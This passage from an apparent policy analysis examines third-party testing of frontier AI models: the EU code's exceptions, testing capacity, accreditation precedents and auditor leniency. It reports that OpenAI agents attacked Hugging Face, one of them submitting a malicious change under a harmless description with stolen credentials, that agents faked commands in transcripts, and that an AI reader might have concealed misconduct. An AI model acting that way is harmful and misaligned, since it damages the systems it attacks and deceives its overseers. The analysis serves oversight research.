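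A developer could meet these conditions in good faith today. METR and Apollo Research have already committed teams to Anthropic and OpenAI, so another developer that wanted a test for loss of control might run a 20-day call and find every qualified auditor busy.

How much protection remains then depends on how the developer handles the uncertainty. For example, the developer might release a model only if it is confident that the model solves fewer than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 38% in the developer's own tests, and the developer normally adds 8 percentage points in case the tests missed something, for a total of 46%. Without an outside evaluator, it should add more. If it adds 10 points instead of 8, the total is 48% and it can release the model. If it adds 15, the total is 53%, and it must improve its safeguards or hold the model back. The code doesn't specify how much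 to add, so the developer decides, and the AI Office can challenge the decision later.

One failed search can also affect later models. A model that has completed the full risk assessment can serve as the benchmark for the exception for similarly safe models, and the code's conditions for a benchmark don't require outside testing. A developer that releases one model after a failed search may therefore be able to release several equally capable ones without looking for an evaluator. A more capable model would still require a new search.

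Developers also influence whether a search succeeds. A qualified evaluator might turn down a job with a low fee, three days of access and no right to publish. A search on those terms probably wouldn't satisfy the AI Office, since the code also requires adequate time and access. But the AI Office would have to ask what the developer had offered, and the code sets no minimum fee.

Without an exception, a handful of busy evaluators could delay every release in Europe, and developers would be tempted to hire anyone who claimed to be qualified. A developer that admits it found no qualified evaluator at least tells the AI Office that an outside test is missing, whereas a poor test might hide the lack of an adequate one.

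Accreditation could make the exception harder to use. If a public list showed ten firms with proven skill in testing for cyberattacks, and four were available, a developer could hardly claim that it had found no qualified tester. But this only helps if the firms on the list are good. If accreditation were easy to get, a developer could hire the weakest firm and cite its accreditation as proof that the firm was adequately qualified. That could be worse than using the exception, because the developer would no longer have to allow for the lack of an outside test.

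The shortage could also grow because the law may come to cover more models. The Act presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they warned in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules kept applying only to the most advanced models. Otherwise, many more developers could compete for the same evaluators, although the exception for similarly safe models would excuse some of them.

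The code also requires some testing after release, with no exception for a failed search. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories publish their own criteria for choosing these evaluators and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A new firm could use this access to gain the experience it needs for testing before release. But the public already has the model by then, so people may already be using any dangerous ability the evaluators find.

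### The Commission's own experts

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model without relying on evaluators the developer chose. It can do this when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies, or when it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. These experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers.

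Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel that the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts with experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. They serve two-year terms and advise on large-scale risks, evaluation methods and which models should face the stricter rules.

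If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk at EU level, it can also issue a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission start investigating. A third of the members (20 people) can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

Nationality affects who gets a place. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that every EU country must have one to three members. At least 80% of members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries such as Norway, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else. These rules probably help governments trust the panel, but many of the leading specialists in testing frontier models work in the United States or Britain.

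Sixty advisers also can't replace a testing laboratory. TNW reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read the agents' messages and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. An expert working for the Commission would need a large computing budget to avoid the same dependence on the company under investigation.

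The AI Office also needs skilled employees, if only to judge whether outside experts have done good work. In July 2025 the experts behind the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They recommended recruiting as the UK AI Security Institute had, by approaching candidates directly, paying far more than government usually does and hiring quickly.

### Britain starts with people

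The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole market for checking AI, from bias in hiring software to the risks of highly capable models. The government counted 524 companies in that market in Britain and estimated that they employed 12,500 people. Very few of those workers are likely to have tested a frontier model. The government also said that the quality of what these companies sell was unclear, and that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

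It compared three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What someone would check | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | A person's skills, knowledge and experience | Firms can show that their staff are competent, and newcomers have a clearer way into the work | It depends on training courses and an agreed list of skills, which are still lacking |
| Certify processes | A particular method, such as a test for bias | Customers get more consistent services | Methods are still changing, and certification can be slow and expensive |
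| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation can do stated work competently and impartially | Customers at home and abroad can recognise a credible firm | There are few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |

The government preferred to start by certifying people. It thought the market was too immature for the other two options to work well yet, though it expected both to be useful later. It warned that certifying processes might give the false impression that experts agreed on a method. It also cited the certification of cybersecurity products, which takes six months to a year on average and costs so much that many firms don't seek it. With a similar delay, a test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date before it was certified.

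Starting by certifying people makes sense for frontier testing too, because much depends on a few individuals' skill at getting the best performance out of a model. A certificate could help Larkfield recognise such a person when hiring. But it wouldn't show whether Larkfield had a safe place to run the test, or whether its managers would let that person delay a report. Accreditation is better suited to checking those things because it assesses the firm.

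The first certificates may not cover this kind of testing, because the government suggested starting with AI auditing, which it considered relatively mature. It had worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study the skills auditors need. They found that technical roles require deeper knowledge of complex AI systems, while governance roles depend more on skills such as leadership and strategy. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, they found, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

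Progress since then has mostly been organisational. The government asked a consortium to write a code of ethics, list the skills that assessors need and work out what information they need from clients, within its first year, before moving on to a certification or registration scheme. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on creating a profession, and that techUK leads an industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, and the AI Security Institute are working on innovation and measurement. Meanwhile, UKAS has kept developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems, which doesn't require them to test a model.

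The part of the roadmap closest to frontier testing is an £11 million fund for new ways to find and address the risks of highly capable AI. The government planned to open it to applications in spring 2026. The fund is much smaller than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, but it could pay for better test methods, which any future accreditation scheme would need.

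## How much testing capacity could accreditation add, and how soon?

Accreditation adds testing capacity only if it leads firms to hire and train people they otherwise wouldn't have, or leads developers to use competent testers they would otherwise have passed over.

Accreditation would make it easier for developers to choose a tester. Today a developer's own experts have to spend time judging an unfamiliar firm's skill, and an official list would save some of that work. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud computing services for federal agencies, likewise named an approved list of assessors as one benefit of accreditation when it was setting up its own scheme (FedRAMP, 2012). It also named consistent assessments and independence from the cloud companies.

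Published accreditation criteria would also show new firms what they need to build. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary certification firm, is considering spending $5 million on a closed test network and a team of six. Without the criteria, it might spend the money and then find that developers wanted something else. A law requiring developers to use accredited firms would further reduce the risk, because Larkfield could expect customers.

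But the accreditation process can also slow firms down. A fee that is trivial for Accenture might deter a five-person specialist firm, and a firm waiting for review has to keep paying its testers. The accreditation body would also have to borrow specialists to judge applicants, though the time required looks manageable and is far less than training the newcomers would take. If 20 firms applied, each for two risk areas, and two specialists spent two weeks on each area, the reviews would take 160 person-weeks, or a year's work for three or four people.

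### How many testers would be enough?

This is a rough estimate of how many testers the field would need, and every input is an assumption. If five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs a separate test campaign in four risk areas, that makes 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 campaigns a year. At 30 person-weeks each, the campaigns would take 3,600 person-weeks, or 80 full-time testers working 45 weeks a year.

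Thirty person-weeks is about what seven or eight people can do in 20 working days, the time the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Some evidence supports the other assumptions too, and the table shows how changing only one of them affects the total.

| Assumption | Starting figure | Figures from real cases | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 6 companies signed the White House accord. The experts behind the EU code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 to follow it | 80 to 240 |
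| Releases per developer each year | 6 | About 9, if Anthropic keeps finishing three models every four months and each needs testing | 120 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 4 in both Amodei's proposal and the EU code | 80 |
| Person-weeks per campaign | 30 | From 3 (one METR employee attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems) to 104 (Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI for four months) | 8 to 277 |

The length of a campaign affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of about 35, while the number of developers changes it by a factor of three. The two extremes in length show how much "testing" can vary, but neither was a standard pre-release test. METR's employee was probing one kind of safeguard, and Apollo Research's team is studying several questions about how OpenAI trains and uses its models.

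The number of testers needed depends partly on what the regulator counts as a test. If it accepted tests that took three person-weeks, eight testers would be enough, and it could say there was no longer a shortage. The number of accredited firms is therefore weak evidence of capacity unless accreditation also specifies how much work a test involves.

Some releases may need no outside test. If half the 30 releases each year were similar enough to earlier models to qualify for the EU code's exception, 40 testers would be enough. But these figures are annual averages, and demand would be higher in some months. With seven or eight people on each campaign, 80 testers can run ten campaigns at once, while three developers planning releases for the same month would need 12 campaigns. Testers also aren't interchangeable, since a virologist can't fill in for a hacker.

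### The first year of training

Suppose the field trained 80 newcomers, and each took up a quarter of one specialist's time for a year. That would take the equivalent of 20 specialists away from testing. If the field started with 40 specialists (another assumption, though METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff of all kinds), they would complete 30 campaigns that year instead of 60.

The newcomers could make up for the lost work in their first year if they worked at a quarter of a specialist's pace, since 80 × 0.25 = 20. If they produced nothing usable until the second year and then worked at half a specialist's pace, the field would recover the lost work about six months into that year and be ahead from then on, with the equivalent of 80 specialists.

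In practice, some newcomers would probably quit, and some would never get good at drawing out a model's abilities. Others would already have half the skills. An experienced penetration tester has to learn about models but not about hacking, so capacity for cyber tests could grow faster than capacity for biology tests. Training only 20 people a year would take just five specialists away from testing, but it would take four years to reach 80.

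Accreditation helps expand testing capacity if it gives firms a reason to pay for trainees. But if a law made accredited tests compulsory straight away, demand would jump just when the specialists were busiest teaching.

### FedRAMP started quickly and got stuck later

FedRAMP expected to publish its first list of assessors in mid-April 2012. Washington Technology's *GSA taps 9 as FedRAMP third-party assessment organizations* (2012) reported the first nine names on 15 May, and Deltek, which tracks government contracting, counted about 16 by mid-December. In 2013 FedRAMP brought in an accreditation body, A2LA, to vet assessors. A2LA accredited its first assessor in July 2014, according to MeriTalk.

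FedRAMP could start fast because federal computer systems already had to meet detailed security rules, so FedRAMP could test applicants on their knowledge of those rules. There are no comparably settled rules for testing frontier AI models.

The backlog came later, in the government's own office, where FedRAMP's staff still did a final review of each cloud service after outside assessors had examined it. By mid-2024, approvals took more than a year on average, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, according to *FedRAMP Built a Modern Foundation in FY25* (FedRAMP, 2025). By April 2025 the queue was down to 25 services, the shortest since July 2022, according to a monthly update (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP approved 144 services in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared the backlog that September, according to its timeline. GSA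 put the new approval time at about five weeks.

FedRAMP gained part of that speed by checking less. Its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and instead checked whether agencies had the information they needed to decide for themselves. That may have been sensible for cloud services, but it means the five-week figure doesn't measure how long the old review would take.

A scheme for frontier models could have the same problem if officials have to read every report. California's advisers want licensed assessors to send the state their unredacted findings. If an official spent two weeks on each of 120 reports, the state would need more than five full-time staff who understood the tests. They would be hard to hire for the same reasons that testers are.

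### Medical devices took years

The EU's experience with medical devices is less encouraging, because approval was slow even though most of the applicants had done similar work for years. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules and made existing notified bodies apply again. *EC Discusses Notified Body Designation Progress* (Brennan, 2020) reported that the EU had approved nine bodies by January 2020, four months before the new rules were then due to apply, although 40 of the 49 existing ones had applied. Seven years after the regulation came into force, there were still fewer approved bodies than under the old rules, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*.

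According to a consultant's guide from MedDeviceGuide, approval takes 18 to 24 months, partly because national authorities and the European Commission assess each applicant jointly. The guide isn't a strong source, but the slow growth in the number of approved bodies is consistent with its estimate. The table combines yearly counts of approved bodies from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) with figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), including the institute's count for 2026.

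| Date | Approved bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 25 (figure for 2021) | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 (figure for 2022) | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 (figure for 2023) | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Only part of the gap of almost 15,000 in the last row is backlog. The applications include some that manufacturers withdrew, some that the bodies refused, and requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates. But manufacturers do wait a long time, typically 13 to 18 months for complex products, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*.

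The number of bodies is also a misleading measure of capacity. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while at least half had issued 68 or fewer. If frontier testing developed in the same way, two of 20 listed firms might do most of the testing.

### Defence contractors and the pause of July 2026

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, checks whether companies that supply the US Defense Department protect sensitive information. The department created it in 2020 and simplified it after complaints about cost. A private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, approves the firms that do these checks, and each firm must first pass a government inspection of its own computer security.

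By December 2025 the Cyber AB had approved 92 firms, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Another 14 had passed the inspection and were waiting for approval, and 14 more were waiting for the inspection. So almost six years after the programme began, nearly a quarter of these 120 firms were still waiting. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed 11 approved firms and found that, despite the slow pace, officials had failed to properly complete at least one required check for each firm.

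Together, the firms could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. Similar rules for frontier testing would leave very few candidates, since METR was founded only in 2022.

Sources disagree about whether CMMC had enough assessors. Experts who spoke to ExecutiveGov in 2026 wanted more, to reduce long waits and high costs. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors completed 125 certifications in February but could have done 1,496. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) also blames contractors, saying they hadn't prepared. Both companies sell help with preparation, so they have an interest in blaming poor preparation.

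ISI's estimate of capacity looks optimistic. To reach it with only two assessors per assessment, each of the 633 assessors would have had to work on almost five assessments a month, though there may have been somewhat more assessors by February. Summit 7 also reports 279 certifications in June, more than twice February's total, so assessors evidently did have some spare capacity in February.

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the next phase of its CMMC programme, which would have required many more contractors to get an outside assessment from November. It gave the cost to small businesses as the main reason, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The department also removed requirements for outside assessments from active tenders while it reviewed the programme. An assessment firm that had hired staff for a rush in November could no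 longer be sure of that demand. Accreditation makes it safer for firms to invest in staff only while they believe that demand will last.

GAO also found that updating the training and exams for assessors could take up to a year after the government finalises a new version of the security rules. A similar delay could be worse for AI, because frontier developers release several generations of models in a year.

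### When could California get new testers?

California's criteria for independent verification organizations are due by 1 May 2027. FedRAMP published its first list of accredited assessors about three months after the February 2012 slides. At that pace, California's first organizations would appear around August 2027. If approval took the 18 to 24 months that MedDeviceGuide gives for medical devices, they would appear between November 2028 and May 2029.

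Approval by August 2027 is plausible only for organisations that can already do the work, such as METR or SecureBio, and approving them wouldn't create any new testers. A firm that waits for the criteria before recruiting would then need perhaps another year to train people. California's scheme will therefore probably add little capacity for dangerous-capability tests before 2028, and most of any increase could come later. Firms that hire before the criteria appear could move faster, but they would take the risk that accreditation is supposed to reduce.

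### What approval can't supply

Even a large number of well-trained testers would still need experts on each danger, useful access to the model, computing power, and time from the developer's staff, none of which an accreditation body can provide. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shows how much access, computing power, and staff time can matter.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and look at more data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300. If the company hadn't invited them back, they would have had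 to base their conclusions on less than a quarter of that material.

Computing is expensive too. If each of the 120 campaigns used about $400,000 of credits, as METR's investigation did, the total would be $48 million a year. Paying 80 testers $503,000 each, the highest salary METR has advertised, would cost about $40 million. Most campaigns should need much less computing than METR's investigation did, but a scheme that pays only for testers could still leave them unable to work.

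Besides money, the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI controlled how fast they could use its models. It first let them process 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), then raised the limit to 400 million. The filters that restrict what its models will do with hacking material also hindered the work until OpenAI supplied a version without them.

The three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and other staff collected data for them during what METR called an unusually busy period. A developer in the calculation above would host 24 campaigns a year. If each campaign took three weeks of one employee's time, the total would be 72 person-weeks, or less than two full-time jobs. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay for that, but the work would be hard to fit in because the questions would go to the few people who know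 the model best, shortly before a release.

In other industries, too, clients do much of the work. The Defense Department expected a small contractor's first outside assessment to cost about $102,000, with only about $31,000 going to the assessment firm. Most of the rest would cover the contractor's own preparation and time. GMP Compliance reports survey figures in which manufacturers account for 61% of the time spent on certification and notified bodies for 39%.

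Even with this help, METR answered only a limited set of questions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that an investigation which also traced the agents' behaviour back to their training could take weeks or months. It would need deep access too.

### Can AI do some of the testing?

METR's investigators couldn't have read the transcripts themselves, because many were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, then 1,300 transcripts would contain about 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly 5 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, would need about 180 years. So the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

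But the AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

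The investigators couldn't check everything, because the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, although the only ones METR found were small tests that were easy to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have lied about what it read, because it had taken part in the attack.

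TNW reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation". In the same outlet, Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made a similar criticism, describing flawed tools used to supplement "completely inadequate human time". Their criticism has merit, but METR disclosed these problems in detail, and the alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

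Testers could measure some of the errors by hiding transcripts of known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many an AI reader finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its true success rate on similar cases is probably between about 70% and 97%. The test wouldn't show whether the AI would miss a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to plant. Using another company's model as the reader would reduce the risk of an AI concealing misconduct by a model like itself, but the developer would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential information.

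AI would probably reduce the number of testers needed by less than it first appears. Suppose a campaign takes 30 person-weeks: 10 for designing the tests, 8 for running them, 8 for reading transcripts and 4 for writing the report. If AI cut the reading by three-quarters, it would save 6 person-weeks, but checking its work might take 2. If it also halved the time spent running the tests, the campaign would take 22 person-weeks, and the field would need about 59 testers instead of 80. AI could save more if it became good at designing tests, or less if testers used the extra time to examine more transcripts.

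The saving also depends on who checks the AI's work. METR's investigators caught some of the AI readers' mistakes because they knew what such agents do and what a sound analysis looks like. Larkfield's new recruits could use the same AI model to produce a thousand pages just as fast, but they would be much less likely to notice the mistakes in them.

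## Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

Suppose a state has approved two firms to test frontier models for hacking ability. Larkfield, the imaginary certification company, has trained a good team and asks for 20 working days and $1 million. Its rival, Brightmoor, asks for five days and $300,000. Both have the same approval, so a report from either firm satisfies customers, insurers and any law that requires a test.

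The developer saves $700,000 by choosing Brightmoor, but the time probably matters more. If each day's delay in releasing a model costs $1 million in lost sales, Larkfield's extra 15 days would cost $15 million. Larkfield would be the more expensive choice even if it charged nothing. To win clients it has to work faster, and the easiest work to cut is the slow process of getting the model to perform at its best, because few readers of the audit report would notice.

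Auditors can also compete on leniency without lying. Suppose five honest testers would report that the same model solves 30%, 34%, 38%, 42% and 46% of a set of hacking tasks, because some are better than others at drawing out its abilities. A developer that has worked with all five knows which one tends to report low scores and can hire it. The published figure is then 30%, although the most skilful tester would have reported 46%.

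### Scholl's objection and Freedman's case

The policy analyst Keller Scholl applied this argument to the licensed verifiers that Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, campaigns for. His article, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, was a reply to one by Freedman. Scholl expects the verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost, because a stricter firm would lose its clients.

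In some markets, customers would correct this leniency. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they could be inside if it burns down. Scholl doubts that AI customers will be as careful. Some may even like a lightly tested model because they think the developer concentrated on useful features instead. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would also fall on other people.

Freedman's case depends on holding verifiers responsible for results. In a Fathom statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on licensed assessors, he called for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold both developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and a verifier whose clients fall short could lose its licence. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* adds that developers with good practices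 would gain a competitive advantage, which would give them a reason to want a respected verifier.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) also point out that the public knows about the hacking incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. A somewhat lenient verifier might still be better than relying on voluntary disclosure.

Freedman's argument works only if bad verification is discovered soon enough to matter. Suppose leniency earns Brightmoor an extra $3 million a year and its licence is worth $20 million. The threat of losing the licence deters Brightmoor only if its chance of getting caught each year is above 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If only a catastrophe would expose its weak tests, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, one-fifteenth of what Brightmoor gains from leniency.

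The government also has to be willing to revoke an auditor's licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. The problem would be worse for AI. If only three firms could test for biological weapons risks, closing one would remove a third of the supply.

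Voluntary participation is a further difficulty. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, AI companies opt in to verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. A company could therefore leave a strict verifier for a more lenient one, or go without verification.

Scholl also has to assume that developers want an easy test. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently chosen METR and Apollo Research, which have a record of embarrassing findings, without any law requiring it. Developers have their own reasons to find out whether a model will attack somebody's network. A company that volunteers for testing to gain trust also has a reason to pick a credible tester, but that reason weakens when everyone has to be tested. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely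 to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on this question comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years working with the state's pollution regulator to change how the auditors worked, and described the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

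Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system the researchers studied, each factory hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator.

Gujarat's rules for auditors looked strict. The state already had a form of accreditation, in which every member of an audit team needed a degree in a relevant subject and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

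Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest, whom they chose at random:

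- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

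Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The figures are approximate and cover all pollutants together.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
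| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had been cheating. For example, they reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for fine particles from boilers, but rechecks found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, which made factories look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

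Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at factories that hired them directly. This is awkward for accreditation, which is a judgment about a firm, because the same certified firm was more or less honest depending on who chose it, who paid it and whether anyone might check its work.

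Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the 0.21 estimate comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

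The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for those factories. Factories apparently cleaned up when an honest report was likely to cost them more than cleaning up would.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every factory in the reformed group. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have started colluding with the people who rechecked their work.

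### Does the result apply to AI?

Auditors of frontier AI models have much the same incentive to go easy as auditors of factories in Gujarat, because a developer can also choose among approved firms and remember which were easy to work with. Approval, limits on long relationships and the threat of losing a licence weren't enough to prevent lenient audits in Gujarat, and there is no good reason to think they would be in California.

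AI tests are much harder to recheck, though. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, using the same technology and procedures. Repeating a dangerous-capability test means assembling another skilled team and persuading the developer to give it access. If the field ran 120 test campaigns a year, repeating 20% of them would take about 16 full-time testers in addition to the 80 who ran the originals.

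A disagreement between two testers would also be harder to interpret. When auditors in Gujarat kept reporting half the pollution that a college measured ten days later, dishonesty was the likely explanation. If Brightmoor reports that a model solves 30% of the tasks and a second team gets 45%, Brightmoor may have been lenient, or the second team may have given the model better tools.

This affects how well rechecks deter lenient testing. Suppose an official body rechecks 20% of reports and detects leniency in half of the lenient ones it rechecks. Each lenient report then has a 10% chance of exposure. If Brightmoor files five lenient reports in a year, its chance of getting caught is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is above the 15% needed to deter it. If rechecks detected leniency only one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 10%, and Brightmoor would still profit from being lenient.

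Cheaper checks could catch some problems. A second team could reread a sample of transcripts and rerun a few tasks. This would reveal invented results and careless scoring, but might not reveal that the model had poor tools. Developers could also give several evaluators the same access, as more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators recommended in a letter that Jefferson Public Radio described. It would then be easier to notice if one firm's results were always the most reassuring.

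Finally, factories cleaned up because a regulator received their audit reports and could punish them. If only the developer reads an AI audit, nobody else can act on it, even if the audit is honest.

### Rating agencies and breast implants

The problem also affects well-known firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the bonds were. The US government officially recognised the main agencies, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. According to Scholl, when an analyst at one agency thought a bond didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. He argues that a strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings would come years later and would never be large enough to close an agency.

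Scholl was writing an opinion article, but the research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports him. Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than its new-business team, so the agency had staff who could do better. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

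The law also required little of the agencies. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission supervise them but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or their methods. In 2008 the commission's staff reported that the agencies they had examined did not verify the information about the underlying loans, and that no rule required them to. An agency could therefore keep its official status while rating bonds using data it had not checked.

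The case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is different. PIP sold implants for hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, an EU notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder later admitted telling staff to hide the truth from TÜV. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

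A German woman who had received PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine business records. But they had to stay alert and act if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. French courts were divided over whether TÜV had been negligent until a Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that it had.

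None of this shows that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fees. The main failure was that an assessor could do roughly what the law required, on dates the client knew in advance, without ever testing what was inside the product. The EU has since made notified bodies audit such manufacturers without notice at least once every five years.

An AI developer could exploit the same gap by giving testers one version of a model and releasing another that it had trained further. An auditor who reviewed the developer's procedures might find a record of a properly run test and not realize that the released model was different. The auditor would need a duty to check that the two versions match, for example by comparing their digital fingerprints.

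### Needing to be let back in

A frontier AI developer has influence even over a tester that charges nothing, because the tester can't start until the developer provides the model and will need its help again for the next one. An environmental auditor is less dependent on the company it audits, since it can measure what comes out of a chimney if it has the right instruments.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they leave unsaid as a result. Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" on auditors to keep AI companies happy, though METR takes no fees from those companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed in writing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to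 stay on cordial terms with them.

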